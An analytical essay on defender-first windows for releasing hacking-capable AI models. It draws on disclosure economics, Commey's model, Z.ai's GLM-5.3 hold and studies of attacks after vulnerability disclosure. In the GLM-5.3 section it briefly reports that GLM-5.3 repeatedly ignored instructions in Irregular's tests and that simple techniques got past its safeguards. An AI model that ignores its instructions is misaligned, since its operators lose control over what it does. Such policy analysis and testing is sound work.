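Supporters of giving defenders access first agree with opponents of open weights that a new capability can do a lot of damage if attackers get it before anyone has prepared. They also agree with advocates of openness that secrets leak and rivals catch up, so nobody can withhold much forever. They therefore want to delay public release while defenders prepare. Coordinated disclosure already works this way for software flaws, and Anthropic applied the idea to an AI model with Project Glasswing, its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Whether the delay helps depends on what people do during it, and two mathematical models help estimate how much they would need to do.

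### Why a deadline can beat both secrecy and instant publication

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, considered a public body such as CERT/CC, an American center that receives reports of flaws. The body gives the vendor a protected period to write a patch before the public learns of the flaw. Because the vendor bears only part of its users' losses, it patches later than would be best for everyone unless someone presses it. Arora and colleagues concluded that neither instant disclosure nor permanent secrecy is the best policy, because secrecy lets the vendor work at its own pace and instant disclosure exposes users to every attacker until the vendor has a patch.

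As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a patch that is ready on day T costs the vendor $3.24 million ÷ T, so a faster patch costs more. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who have found it on their own do $1,000 of damage a day. After publication, the damage is $36,000 a day until the patch is released. The vendor bears a tenth of the damage, in lost sales and reputation.

If nobody ever publishes the vulnerability, each day of delay costs the vendor only $100, and its total cost is lowest if it patches on day 180. Counting everyone's losses, the best date would be about day 57. A 60-day deadline for publication gets close to that, because it leads the vendor to patch on day 60. Patching on day 61 would save it about $900 on the patch but cost it $3,600 in damage, since attackers would by then have the details. Patching on day 59 would cost it about $900 more and save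 it only $100.

| Policy | Day of patch | Cost of patch | Damage from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 180 | $18,000 | $180,000 | $198,000 |
| Publish at once | 30 | $108,000 | $1,080,000 | $1,188,000 |
| Publish after 20 days | 30 | $108,000 | $380,000 | $488,000 |
| Publish after 60 days | 60 | $54,000 | $60,000 | $114,000 |
| Publish after 90 days | 90 | $36,000 | $90,000 | $126,000 |

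A deadline can also be too short. If this vendor gets only 20 days, it still takes 30 to release a patch, because working faster would cost it more than the bad publicity. The flaw is then public for ten days before users can patch it.

A deadline puts pressure on the vendor only because damage jumps on the day of publication. If attackers already have the flaw, publishing at once adds no damage, and the vendor is already under as much pressure as publication could apply. Schneier described roughly this situation in defending full disclosure. Short of that, the more rediscovery there is, the shorter the best deadline. If the damage during secrecy in the example were $4,000 a day instead of $1,000, the best deadline would fall to 30 days, the shortest that this vendor would meet. Project Zero and Anthropic cut their deadlines in November 2026 because of the same worry about rediscovery.

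The example assumes, too optimistically, that the damage stops when the patch appears, which was far from true of React2Shell. A hurried patch may also fail to fix the flaw, and Arora and colleagues treat the protected period as affecting the quality of the patch as well as its speed.

### What releasing a model adds, and to whom

Commey adapts this reasoning to AI models. The developer gives the model to selected defenders on the first day and publishes the weights after a window of length τ. The chance that someone rediscovers the flaw corresponds to the chance that a skilled attacker finds a substitute for the model. The vendor's patch corresponds to the defenders' deployment, when the protection they built with the model is working.

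Commey's adaptation leaves out the deadline pressure in the older argument. Arora and colleagues' vendor works faster because publication is coming, while Commey's defenders work at the same speed whether they have two weeks or two years. Commey's model therefore undervalues short windows if real defenders speed up under a deadline, and overvalues long ones if they slow down when they have plenty of time.

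Commey's result that release adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's capability after t years follows from the assumption that each group has a constant chance of obtaining a substitute, at a rate of λ per year. If we divide t years into n short steps, the probability that the group fails to get a substitute is 1 − λt/n in any one step and (1 − λt/n)^n in every step. As the steps get shorter, the second probability approaches e^(−λt). That is the chance that the group would still have no substitute without a release, so it is also the fraction of the model's usefulness, q, that release adds.

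At the rates Commey assumes, 0.95 a year for skilled attackers (λS) and 0.70 for ordinary defenders (λD), the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year release has added more to defenders than to skilled attackers, and most of all to opportunistic attackers, who had almost no other route, but the choice of one year matters a good deal:

| Time after release | Added to skilled attackers | Added to ordinary defenders | Extra usefulness to skilled attackers that would cancel the defenders' lead |
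|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.96q | 0.97q | 1% |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | 28% |
| 3 years | 0.06q | 0.12q | 112% |

In the first weeks after release, hardly anyone has a substitute for the model, so release adds nearly its full capability to every group, and a slight difference in usefulness decides who gains more. Commey's starting values make the model 16% more useful to skilled attackers than to defenders. With those values, release adds more to skilled attackers for about the first seven months and more to defenders after that. This comparison leaves out a further benefit that Commey credits to having many defenders at work on different systems. It is a fairly good argument for giving defenders access first, because release favors attackers most in its early months, when a head start could still protect people.

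Permanent restriction has the opposite weakness, because skilled attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders. Commey discounts the future at 35% a year, so early access counts for more than late access. With that weighting, skilled attackers would have a substitute 73% of the time under permanent restriction, and defenders 67% of the time. The gap is small, and it exists only because Commey assumes that skilled attackers are faster.

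### The chance that defenders finish in time

A window gives defenders a real head start only if they deploy their protection before the weights come out and before a skilled attacker finds a substitute. Suppose they finish at an average rate of μ per year. The chance that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt, and the chance that the attacker still has nothing at that time is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

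chance of a head start = ∫ from 0 to τ of μe^(−μt) × e^(−λS·t) dt = μ/(μ+λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat the attacker if the race had no time limit. The second is the chance that either side has won by the time the window closes.

Commey assumes that μ is 2.5 a year, so that deployment takes nearly five months on average. A more optimistic assumption is one month, or μ = 12. With λS at 0.95, the chances are:

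| Average time to deploy | 14-day window | 90-day window | Window with no end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 36% | 89% | 93% |
| Nearly five months | 9% | 42% | 72% |

The two-week window does badly mainly because it is short. Even if no attacker ever found a substitute, defenders who need a month on average would finish within 14 days only 37% of the time. They would need to average about 20 days to have an even chance. Fast attackers matter more in longer windows. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If skilled attackers waited four months on average, the 90-day figure for defenders who need a month would fall from 89% to 78%.

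A long window can also do defenders little good. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy and attackers need three months to find a substitute. A one-year window then gives defenders an 11% chance of a head start, and a longer window would not noticeably raise that chance.

One month seems an optimistic average, because defenders have to run the model, check which of its findings are real, get the maintainers to write fixes, and then get people to install them. For React2Shell, the maintainers had already written the patch and the vulnerability was widely discussed in the industry, yet nine days later more than half of the addresses in the larger Shadowserver count were still unpatched. If a constant share of the remaining systems is patched each day, installation alone takes an average of 13 days or more.

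The formula also models only one representative group of defenders. Commey leaves out defenders who deploy a faulty fix, differences in how quickly organizations act, and leaks from the selected recipients. Leaks can come early. Stable Diffusion's weights stayed secret for only 12 days, less than a two-week window. Coverage matters as much as speed. A hospital that depends on software nobody in the selected group examines gains no protection from the window, even if every member finishes on time. Commey's assumption that the selected group has about half the public's reach is also a guess.

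### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, the company planned to use the time to complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Only verified users in a "trusted access" program would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds before. Commey notes that another Chinese company, Moonshot, had already released weights after a delay, opening hosted access to its Kimi K3 model in July and publishing the weights 11 days later.

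Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5. It was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, though that was up from 24.4% for the earlier GLM-5.2. A model that finds flaws better than it exploits them should be relatively more useful to defenders, who need to find flaws but not exploit them. That advantage shrinks if the attacker has someone skilled enough to write the exploit.

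Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. The license allows people to run the model locally, retrain it and use it commercially, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Only organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before offering the model as a service. This may restrain a large cloud company, but it won't stop a criminal gang from using the model.

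Hardware limits more people than the license does. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, as does GLM-5.2; the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, put the minimum requirement at 217 gigabytes, which few home computers can meet. Even so, Hugging Face's page for the model lists 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. The number of users may be lower than the number of downloads, since one organization may download the files many times.

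If the hold was meant as a defender-first window, the formula gives defenders who need a month on average a 36% chance of success, and 9% at Commey's slower speed. The true odds were probably lower, because outsiders had some access during the hold. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through Z.ai's coding subscriptions, from $18 a month, and through its paid API while the weights were still unpublished. Axios, however, described a tiered program that admitted only selected security partners. The most likely explanation for the difference is that ordinary customers got a filtered version and the partners got the sensitive functions. An attacker with a subscription would then have had to get past the filters, and hosted filters have often failed. Z.ai also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash during the hold.

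Z.ai described the two weeks mostly as a safety evaluation, though, and it may be fairer to judge them as one. The model card has long notes on how the company ran its benchmarks but no results from the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what the company looked for or changed. CAISI published an independent assessment on September 17, almost three weeks after the weights came out. Fasano and colleagues reported on September 29 that simple techniques got past the safeguards, and on October 29 AsiaOne reported tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. By then Z.ai could not control how people changed or used the model, as it had acknowledged at launch. An obvious improvement would have been to give outside testers the model during the hold and wait for their results.

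Z.ai's code audits for open-source projects and its offer of model access for defensive work could help defenders however long the hold lasts. Help like this raises μ, and it can continue after the weights are public. Governments can also try to raise μ. On July 14, 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives flaws found with AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. Commey points out that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly the flaws were repaired, which are needed to estimate μ.

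### What would reverse the ranking

Every number Commey put into the model is an assumption. Nobody has measured how long skilled attackers or ordinary defenders take to get an adequate substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, or how many opportunistic attackers a public release would add. The results help show which of these assumptions matter.

At the starting values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, but it only narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards, scoring −1.067 against −1.112 on Commey's scale of overall welfare. Commey warns against reading the window's length as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Across Commey's 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions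 in 6.8%. In nearly a fifth of the cases where the window was best, the result was close to a tie. Permanent control was best in 32.3% of cases when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions and in 7.7% when Commey narrowed them, so the results depend heavily on what an analyst considers plausible.

The amount of misuse by opportunistic attackers is probably the most important unknown. Giving defenders access first delays these attackers, but they still get the full capability at public release, so the delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. In the model, as opportunistic misuse increases, the best policy shifts from immediate release to a period of defender-only access, and then, if skilled attackers are also slow to find substitutes, to permanently restricted access.

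The case for restriction also depends on how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes. In one of Commey's cases, defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and skilled attackers at only 0.2. After a year, release adds 0.82q to the attackers and only 0.22q to the defenders, which is a strong reason for restriction. In the opposite case, where a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding does nothing to that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding could still be worthwhile against other attackers, but someone would have to show that they do enough harm to justify it.

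Commey's assumption that the groups find substitutes independently is also doubtful. If the substitute is a rival's open-weight model, skilled attackers, defenders and opportunists can all download it on the same day. The gap between λS and λD then mostly disappears, and opportunists have a substitute too. The main remaining difference is how quickly each group can put the model to use. When Commey tested such delays, immediate release with safeguards beat the window only if defenders could use the public weights sooner than skilled attackers.

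The best policy also depends on benefits of openness that have little to do with hacking, such as privacy, competition and freedom from a single supplier. In Commey's combinations, permanent control was best 31.5% of the time when these benefits were in the lowest quarter of their range, and 6.5% of the time when they were in the highest. A reader who values these benefits highly will prefer earlier release even with the same estimates of risk.

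Commey would end defenders' exclusive access when they reach milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of the open-source software that others depend on, because the passage of time alone doesn't protect anyone. This is sensible, but it removes the pressure that made the deadline studied by Arora and colleagues work. A vendor that can postpone publication by being slow has less reason to be quick, and the same could be true of defenders with exclusive access. The developer may not be in a hurry either. Commey notes that controlled access protects its subscription revenue whether or not anyone is safer. A fixed final date, with earlier release if defenders reach the milestones sooner, would keep some of the pressure, but it would also mean releasing on that date even if defenders weren't ready.

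## Whether attacks rise when a vulnerability is published

Commey had to assume every number in the comparison of release policies because nobody had measured them for AI models. Better data exist for software flaws. Since the early 2000s, economists and security researchers have counted attacks before and after the flaws became public. These counts all predate AI systems that can write exploits, so today's attackers are probably faster.

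### What an attacker weighs

Arora and Telang, who worked on the theory of disclosure deadlines, also tried to measure how attackers respond to disclosure. Their 2006 paper with Nandkumar, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, begins with a model of an attacker's costs and benefits.

The attacker picks machines at random. A fraction n of machines have the flaw, and the owners of a fraction θ of those have installed a patch, so each attempt succeeds with probability n(1−θ). A success is worth ρ dollars, each attempt costs c, and the attacker can make at most κ attempts. Before starting, the attacker must also write or obtain an exploit, at a fixed cost of C₀. The profit from k attempts is

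profit = ρ × k × n(1−θ) − c × k − C₀.

Every further attempt adds the same amount to the profit, so anyone who attacks at all will make all κ attempts. Attacking pays if

C₀ < κ × (ρ × n(1−θ) − c).

Some attackers are skilled programmers with a low C₀, and others can only use what they find. Total attacks therefore equal κ times the number of potential attackers, times the share who know of the flaw, times the share for whom exploiting it is easy enough.

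Publishing a flaw increases the share of attackers who know of it and usually makes an exploit easier to develop. But it can also reduce attacks, because users who hear of the flaw may switch off the software or take other precautions. A patch protects more machines as people install it, but it also gives attackers information about the flaw.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of machines have the flaw, each success earns $10, each attempt costs 10 cents and the attacker can make 1,000 attempts. The attacker would earn $400 after paying for the attempts. If writing an exploit from scratch costs $500, the attacker stays away. The vendor then releases a patch, and studying it cuts the cost of an exploit to $100. When half the owners have installed the patch, the attempts still earn $150, which is more than the exploit costs, so the attacker goes ahead. The attack stops being profitable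 only when 60% of owners have installed the patch. Here the patch causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened, and quick installation would prevent them.

### Fourteen decoy computers

Arora and colleagues expected attacks to jump after publication and then fall, but acknowledged that the theory could not settle the question. They used honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so researchers can easily pick out attacks, and the count doesn't depend on victims noticing and reporting break-ins.

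Fourteen honeypots running Windows, Linux and other operating systems recorded traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers drew 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database of about 6,000, and matched the traffic against known attack patterns to count the attempts on each flaw. In each period they classed a flaw as secret, published without a patch, or patched. A secret flaw was one that nobody had announced, though some attackers might have known about it. Since the database listed only disclosed flaws, every secret flaw in the sample was later made public.

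The honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws. Over the nine periods, they recorded attacks in only 153 of the 2,952 combinations of flaw and period.

To estimate the effect of publishing, Arora and colleagues calculated how much the average number of attacks on published flaws changed from one period to the next. They subtracted the change for secret flaws, so that a general rise or fall in attacks would cancel out. They made similar comparisons for patching. On average, publishing seemed to add 0.74 attacks per host per day, and patching a published flaw seemed to remove 0.48. Patching a secret flaw seemed to add 0.25, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

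A sign error in the calculation substantially changes these results. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the paper counts this fall of 1.96 as a rise when calculating the averages. With the sign corrected, publishing adds only about 0.25 attacks a day, and patching a known flaw makes almost no difference.

Arora and colleagues also ran a fixed-effects regression, which compares each flaw only with itself at other times and allows for general changes from one period to the next. As published, its results seem to contradict the group comparison, since patching a known flaw now adds attacks. Most of the contradiction comes from the sign error:

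| Change in attacks per host per day | Group comparison, as published | Group comparison, sign corrected | Each flaw compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw | +0.74 | about +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Patching a published flaw | −0.48 | about 0 | +0.17 |
| Patching a secret flaw | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.28 |

The remaining differences arise because the regression uses only flaws that changed status during the study, while the group averages include the many that never did. The results depend heavily on which flaws a researcher compares. When Arora and colleagues left out the fixed effects and compared different flaws, published flaws drew 0.50 more attacks a day than patched ones, but attackers may have preferred the published flaws for reasons other than publication.

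Even the corrected figures are fragile. Period-to-period changes add up to the difference between the first period and the last. Over the whole study, attacks on published flaws fell from 0.22 a day to 0.01, and attacks on secret flaws fell from 2.38 to almost nothing. Publishing therefore appears to add attacks only because attacks on secret flaws fell further. The starting figure of 2.38 has a standard error of 2.22, roughly what one would see if a single flaw out of 38 drew nearly all the attacks, and the average had dropped to 0.11 by the next period.

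The sample also seems to include few flaws that went public without a patch during the study. Secret flaws fell from 38 to 5 and patched ones rose from 210 to 244, but published flaws without a patch stayed between 78 and 80. Most of the secret flaws apparently became public together with a patch, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of publication alone.

In a further regression that accounts for the time since each flaw's publication and patch, patching a known flaw removes about 31 attacks per host per day, after which attacks slowly climb again. Patching a secret flaw causes a spike that fades. The figure of 31 is far too large for a typical flaw, since the honeypots recorded an average of only 0.45 attacks a day on published flaws. It applies to a flaw with a predicted chance of attack close to 100%, and most flaws in the sample drew no attacks.

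### A patch also informs attackers

Arora and colleagues reported that the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was released at the same time, and 40 days after when no patch existed. They inferred that patches give attackers information that helps them develop exploits faster. This is plausible because a patch shows which part of a program the vendor changed, while an announcement may reveal little more than that a flaw exists.

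The averages are weak evidence. The honeypots recorded for only 58 days in more than a year, and none of those days were in June, July or August 2003. They also recorded no attack on an unpatched published flaw less than 95 days after publication, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 40. And vendors may be quicker to patch flaws in widely used software, which are the flaws attackers would prefer anyway.

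Better evidence comes from the browser Firefox, whose developers put security fixes into public code before users received them. Barth, Li and colleagues (2011), in *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, found that an outsider could immediately pick out these fixes from public records on 260 of 300 days of Firefox 3's development. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then disguised the descriptions of its fixes. Barth and colleagues trained a program to guess which changes were security fixes, and calculated that an attacker who examined up to two changes a day would gain five extra months of opportunity in an eight-month period. They measured what an attacker could learn, not what attackers did, but their experiment didn't depend on honeypots or on which flaws attackers chose.

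A vendor therefore cannot fix a flaw without revealing something about it to attackers. Coordinated disclosure delays any spike in attacks until users have a way to protect themselves, but it doesn't remove the risk of one. This also supports Project Zero's decision to stop withholding technical details after a patch appears, although withholding them may still slow less skilled attackers.

### Alarms at 960 companies

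A much larger record comes from intrusion detection systems, which monitor a company's network and raise an alert when traffic matches a known attack pattern. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used alerts from 2006 and 2007 to compare full disclosure with limited disclosure, their term for coordinated disclosure. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, they reported that the data included 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms.

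They combined the alerts with a national database of vulnerabilities and used three statistical models, according to a seminar summary by Bhattacharya. The models cover how attacks on a flaw spread from firm to firm, a firm's daily risk of being attacked for the first time, and the total number of attacks. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the firms, and it raised the daily risk of a first attack. The total number of attacks was about the same under both disclosure methods, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner.

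The effect was stronger when people were reporting many vulnerabilities at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggested that attackers may deliberately concentrate on periods when security staff have too much to do. If so, the many flaws that AI models are now finding could make early publication more dangerous than it was in 2006.

An earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), also studied 960 clients of an American security company. Immediate disclosure again brought attacks forward, but it increased their reach only slightly, and their total volume fell slightly. The two papers very likely share much of their data, so they should count as one piece of evidence. On volume, they support at most the conclusion that immediate disclosure makes little difference.

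The same number of attacks can do more damage if they come sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 attempts over two months however a flaw becomes public, and that 60% of targets are exposed in the first month and 30% in the second. If 300 attempts come in the first month and 700 in the second after limited disclosure, 390 succeed. If 700 come in the first month and 300 in the second after full disclosure, 510 succeed. But if the publicity from full disclosure led users to protect themselves sooner, so that only 45% were exposed in the first month and 15% in the second, 360 would succeed.

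Mitra and Ransbotham lean towards thinking that full disclosure speeds up defenses, because attacks end earlier and they argue that attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working. That is a reasonable inference, but attackers might also stop early because they have already reached most of the firms they could, or because a newer flaw looks more promising. We can't tell from alerts alone which explanation is right, because an alert shows that someone tried an attack but not whether it worked.

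The timing of alerts may also mislead, because an intrusion detection system can recognize an attack only after someone has written a pattern for it. Full disclosure gives the people who write these patterns the details sooner, so it could make attacks appear to start earlier even if they didn't. Any estimate of speed based on alerts has to allow for this.

In the LSE summary, the researchers wrote that their results did not necessarily favor limited disclosure. Answering a question at a 2011 talk, they said the data did not support immediate disclosure for all vulnerabilities either, according to live notes on the blog rud.is.

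Ransbotham's doctoral thesis, *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (2008), had earlier found some support for giving selected defenders a head start. Security companies had begun to pay people who reported flaws to them, and used the information to build protective filters before the flaws became public. The thesis compared flaws reported for rewards with others in two years of alert data. Attackers were just as likely to exploit the rewarded flaws, but less likely to do so in the first week after disclosure, and there were fewer alerts overall. On this evidence, the head start worked even though the information could leak. However, the flaws that people sold may have differed from the rest, for instance by being harder to exploit.

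### Attacks that began before publication

Honeypots and intrusion detection systems are poor at showing how many attackers already know of a flaw when it becomes public. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) tried to measure this with records from 11 million real Windows computers running Symantec security software.

They started with public flaws and the malicious files that Symantec had linked to each of them. Then they looked for the same files in a record of downloads that Symantec had kept since February 2008, which included files that hadn't seemed dangerous at the time. If a malicious file had appeared on someone's computer before the flaw became public, they counted the flaw as a zero-day.

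Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had used before disclosure. Eleven had not been known as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. They treat these durations as lower bounds, because some attacks may have begun before the records did. Secrecy did not protect everyone in the meantime. By their count, attacks on the flaw that the Stuxnet worm used had reached 1.5 million computers before disclosure.

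After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of distinct malicious files that used the flaws rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. For several reasons, these increases are weaker evidence that publication multiplies attacks than they appear to be.

Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before the disclosure date and detections by anti-virus software after it. Anti-virus companies usually write their detection rules for a flaw after its disclosure, so detections would rise somewhat even if attackers did nothing new. The data could also understate the increase, because the detection records begin only in December 2009, when nine of the 18 flaws were already public, and so miss the first weeks of attacks on those flaws.

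The largest multiples also start from very small numbers. Attacks on eight of the 18 flaws had reached three computers or fewer before disclosure, and a thousandfold rise from one attack to 1,000 might still matter little among 11 million machines.

The study has no control group, and it covers only flaws that attackers were already using. Such flaws often become public because attacks on them have grown enough for someone to notice, and those attacks would have kept growing for a while even without publication. Attackers may also hurry to use an exploit before it loses its value. Bilge and Dumitras mention the 2011 break-in at the security company RSA, in which the attackers had sent the same malicious file to 15 organizations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. They also mention the Witty worm of 2004, which appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed, so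 soon that observers suspected its author had the exploit ready before the disclosure.

The method also misses many attacks. It cannot detect attacks through websites or most attacks hidden in documents, and it loses track of malicious files that change from one copy to the next. It missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had listed. Most of these gaps cause it to undercount attacks before disclosure, which exaggerates the rise.

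Even after a heavy discount, most attackers probably learned of these flaws only when they became public. Of the exploited flaws that were not zero-days, attackers used 42% within 30 days of disclosure. This counts against the strongest version of the case for openness, in which attackers already know whatever a researcher might publish. But a few attackers had known of the flaws for most of a year before disclosure. Schneier's argument can still hold if those few do more damage than the many who learn of a flaw at disclosure.

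### Open and closed source code

Hugging Face argues that open code is easier to defend partly because many people can find and fix its flaws. In 2010, Ransbotham tested a related question by comparing how attackers treated vulnerabilities in open and closed source software. He used two years of alerts from the security company SecureWorks, again covering 960 clients.

LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reports that flaws in open-source software were more likely to be attacked and drew more attempts, which came about three days sooner and reached about 50% more of the firms. Ransbotham found that attacks became more likely, earlier and more widespread once security companies had released a detection pattern for a flaw, and suggested that attackers were studying the patterns to learn how to exploit the flaws. If this is right, attackers can learn from even a purely defensive tool, much as they do from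 a patch. But the causation could also run the other way, since companies have the most reason to write patterns for flaws that attackers are about to exploit.

Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, rejected the comparison within a day or so. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (Aitel, 2010), he argued that a single widely exploited flaw in WordPress, the open-source program behind many websites, could skew the result. He also pointed out that Microsoft releases its patches in monthly batches, while open-source projects usually release each fix as soon as it is ready. An attacker needs an exploit for only one flaw in a batch, so the others go unused, and closed software looks safer per flaw than it is. These are convincing reasons to doubt the result, but he offered no analysis showing that it would disappear after accounting for them.

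The study also covers flaws only after someone has found them. Ransbotham (2016) notes in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* that many people can read open code and remove its flaws before a program's release, but attackers can read the same code after release to learn how to exploit any flaw that remains. If attacks on each flaw reach 50% more firms, an open program would need a third fewer flaws than a closed one to give attackers the same total reach. The alerts cannot show whether open programs have that many fewer, because companies may find flaws in closed programs and never report them, as the analyst Jay Lyman told LinuxInsider.

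### What a count of attacks can show

The studies agree fairly well that publication makes attacks start sooner. They disagree about the total number of attacks, largely because they compare different things. Mitra and Ransbotham found equal attack volume between two ways of publishing, but every flaw they compared eventually became public. Their result therefore doesn't show how many attacks there would have been if the finder had kept quiet. Bilge and Dumitras compare secrecy with publication, but only for flaws that attackers already knew about. Arora and colleagues tried the same comparison for ordinary flaws but had too few to do it well. None of these researchers could track a flaw that stayed secret forever, because such a flaw never enters a public database. The effect of a description is also hard to separate from that of any exploit code released with it.

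Honeypots mostly record attackers who try every address they can find. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that their honeypots probably exaggerated trivial attacks and missed sophisticated ones. Attackers have no reason to target a machine with nothing on it, and a machine with no user never opens a malicious attachment. Intrusion detection systems in real organizations can record targeted attacks, but only those that match a known pattern. They also cover only organizations that pay for monitoring, which rarely include town councils and small clinics, although slow patching probably hurts such organizations most.

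Ransbotham and Mitra (2009), in *Choice and Chance*, divided a year of alerts into deliberate attacks on a chosen organization and opportunistic attacks on whoever was vulnerable, and found that the two spread in different ways. Opportunistic attacks can easily make up most of the combined total, while deliberate ones may do more of the damage.

None of the studies measured losses. Arora and colleagues pointed out that damage could be low even when attacks increase, because users may already have installed the patch. The attacks in Bilge and Dumitras' data were also less likely to succeed after disclosure, because anti-virus software could then recognize the malicious files and often stopped them.

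## Whether published exploit code adds to attacks

Studies of disclosure could seldom separate the effect of a written notice from the effect of exploit code released with it. The code is the closer comparison to an AI model that can hack, because a notice mostly helps people who can already write an exploit, while working code and such a model also help people who couldn't. In the terms of Arora and colleagues' model, publishing the code cuts the fixed cost of an exploit to almost nothing for anyone who can download and run it.

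Some exploit code is a proof of concept, which shows that an attack on a flaw works, often without doing harm. Weaponized code is reliable enough for real attacks, and much of it comes in toolkits. Both professional security testers and criminals use the best-known toolkit, Metasploit.

### How often code appears, and how soon

Few vulnerabilities get public exploit code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found that about 4.1% had public exploit code within a year. When code did appear, the median wait was two days, though a few very late releases raised the mean to 91 days.

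Other counts are higher because they cover more sources or more years. *Prioritization to Prediction*, by the security research firm Cyentia Institute, found exploit code for about 22% of the flaws listed from 1999 through 2017. A later volume, covering 2017 to 2020, found it for 6.5%. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), most public exploits from 2006 to 2010 went to an archive called Exploit-DB, while most from 2018 to 2025 went to the code-sharing site GitHub, which now holds about 19,000 exploit repositories covering some 8,000 flaws. A search of Exploit-DB alone will therefore miss much of the recent code.

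Estimates of the delay also depend on the sample. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) found that public code came a median of 12 days after disclosure for serious flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days, but their data would miss any earlier copy posted outside Exploit-DB and the channels they followed. For flaws that attackers care about, the delay is probably closer to days or weeks.

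Bonhomme and Dulaunoy mistakenly logged published exploit code as attacks. That mistake is especially serious here because it makes publishing code increase attacks by definition. When they corrected it, the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

### Code as a predictor of attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System gives defenders a free estimate of how likely attackers are to use a given flaw. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes the original version, which was based on 25,159 flaws published between mid-2016 and mid-2018. Security companies' sensors recorded attacks on 921 of them, or 3.7%, within a year of publication. The share was 16.5% among the 2,212 flaws with a proof of concept in Exploit-DB and about 2.4% among those without one. Among the 283 flaws with weaponized code, it was 37.1%.

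A gap that large could partly reflect which software the flaws were in. Jacobs and colleagues therefore fitted a model that also accounts for the vendor, the type of flaw and the number of web references in its public record:

log odds = −6.18 + 1.50 (if there is a proof of concept) + 2.00 (if there is weaponized code) + terms for vendor, type and references

probability of attack = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

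The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Adding 1.50 to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Without adjustment, a proof of concept is associated with odds about eight times higher. The vendor, the type of flaw and the separate term for weaponized code account for some of the difference. Adjusting for a flaw's references may remove too much of the association, because those references often include links to the exploit code itself.

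Jacobs and colleagues applied the model to BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop software for which both kinds of code existed. The model gave it a 95% chance of attack within a year. Removing the two terms for code lowers the estimate to 37%, still ten times the average for all flaws. Attackers would have had good reason to exploit BlueKeep even if nobody had published exploit code. For an obscure flaw with a 2% chance of attack, adding both kinds of code raises the estimate to 40%.

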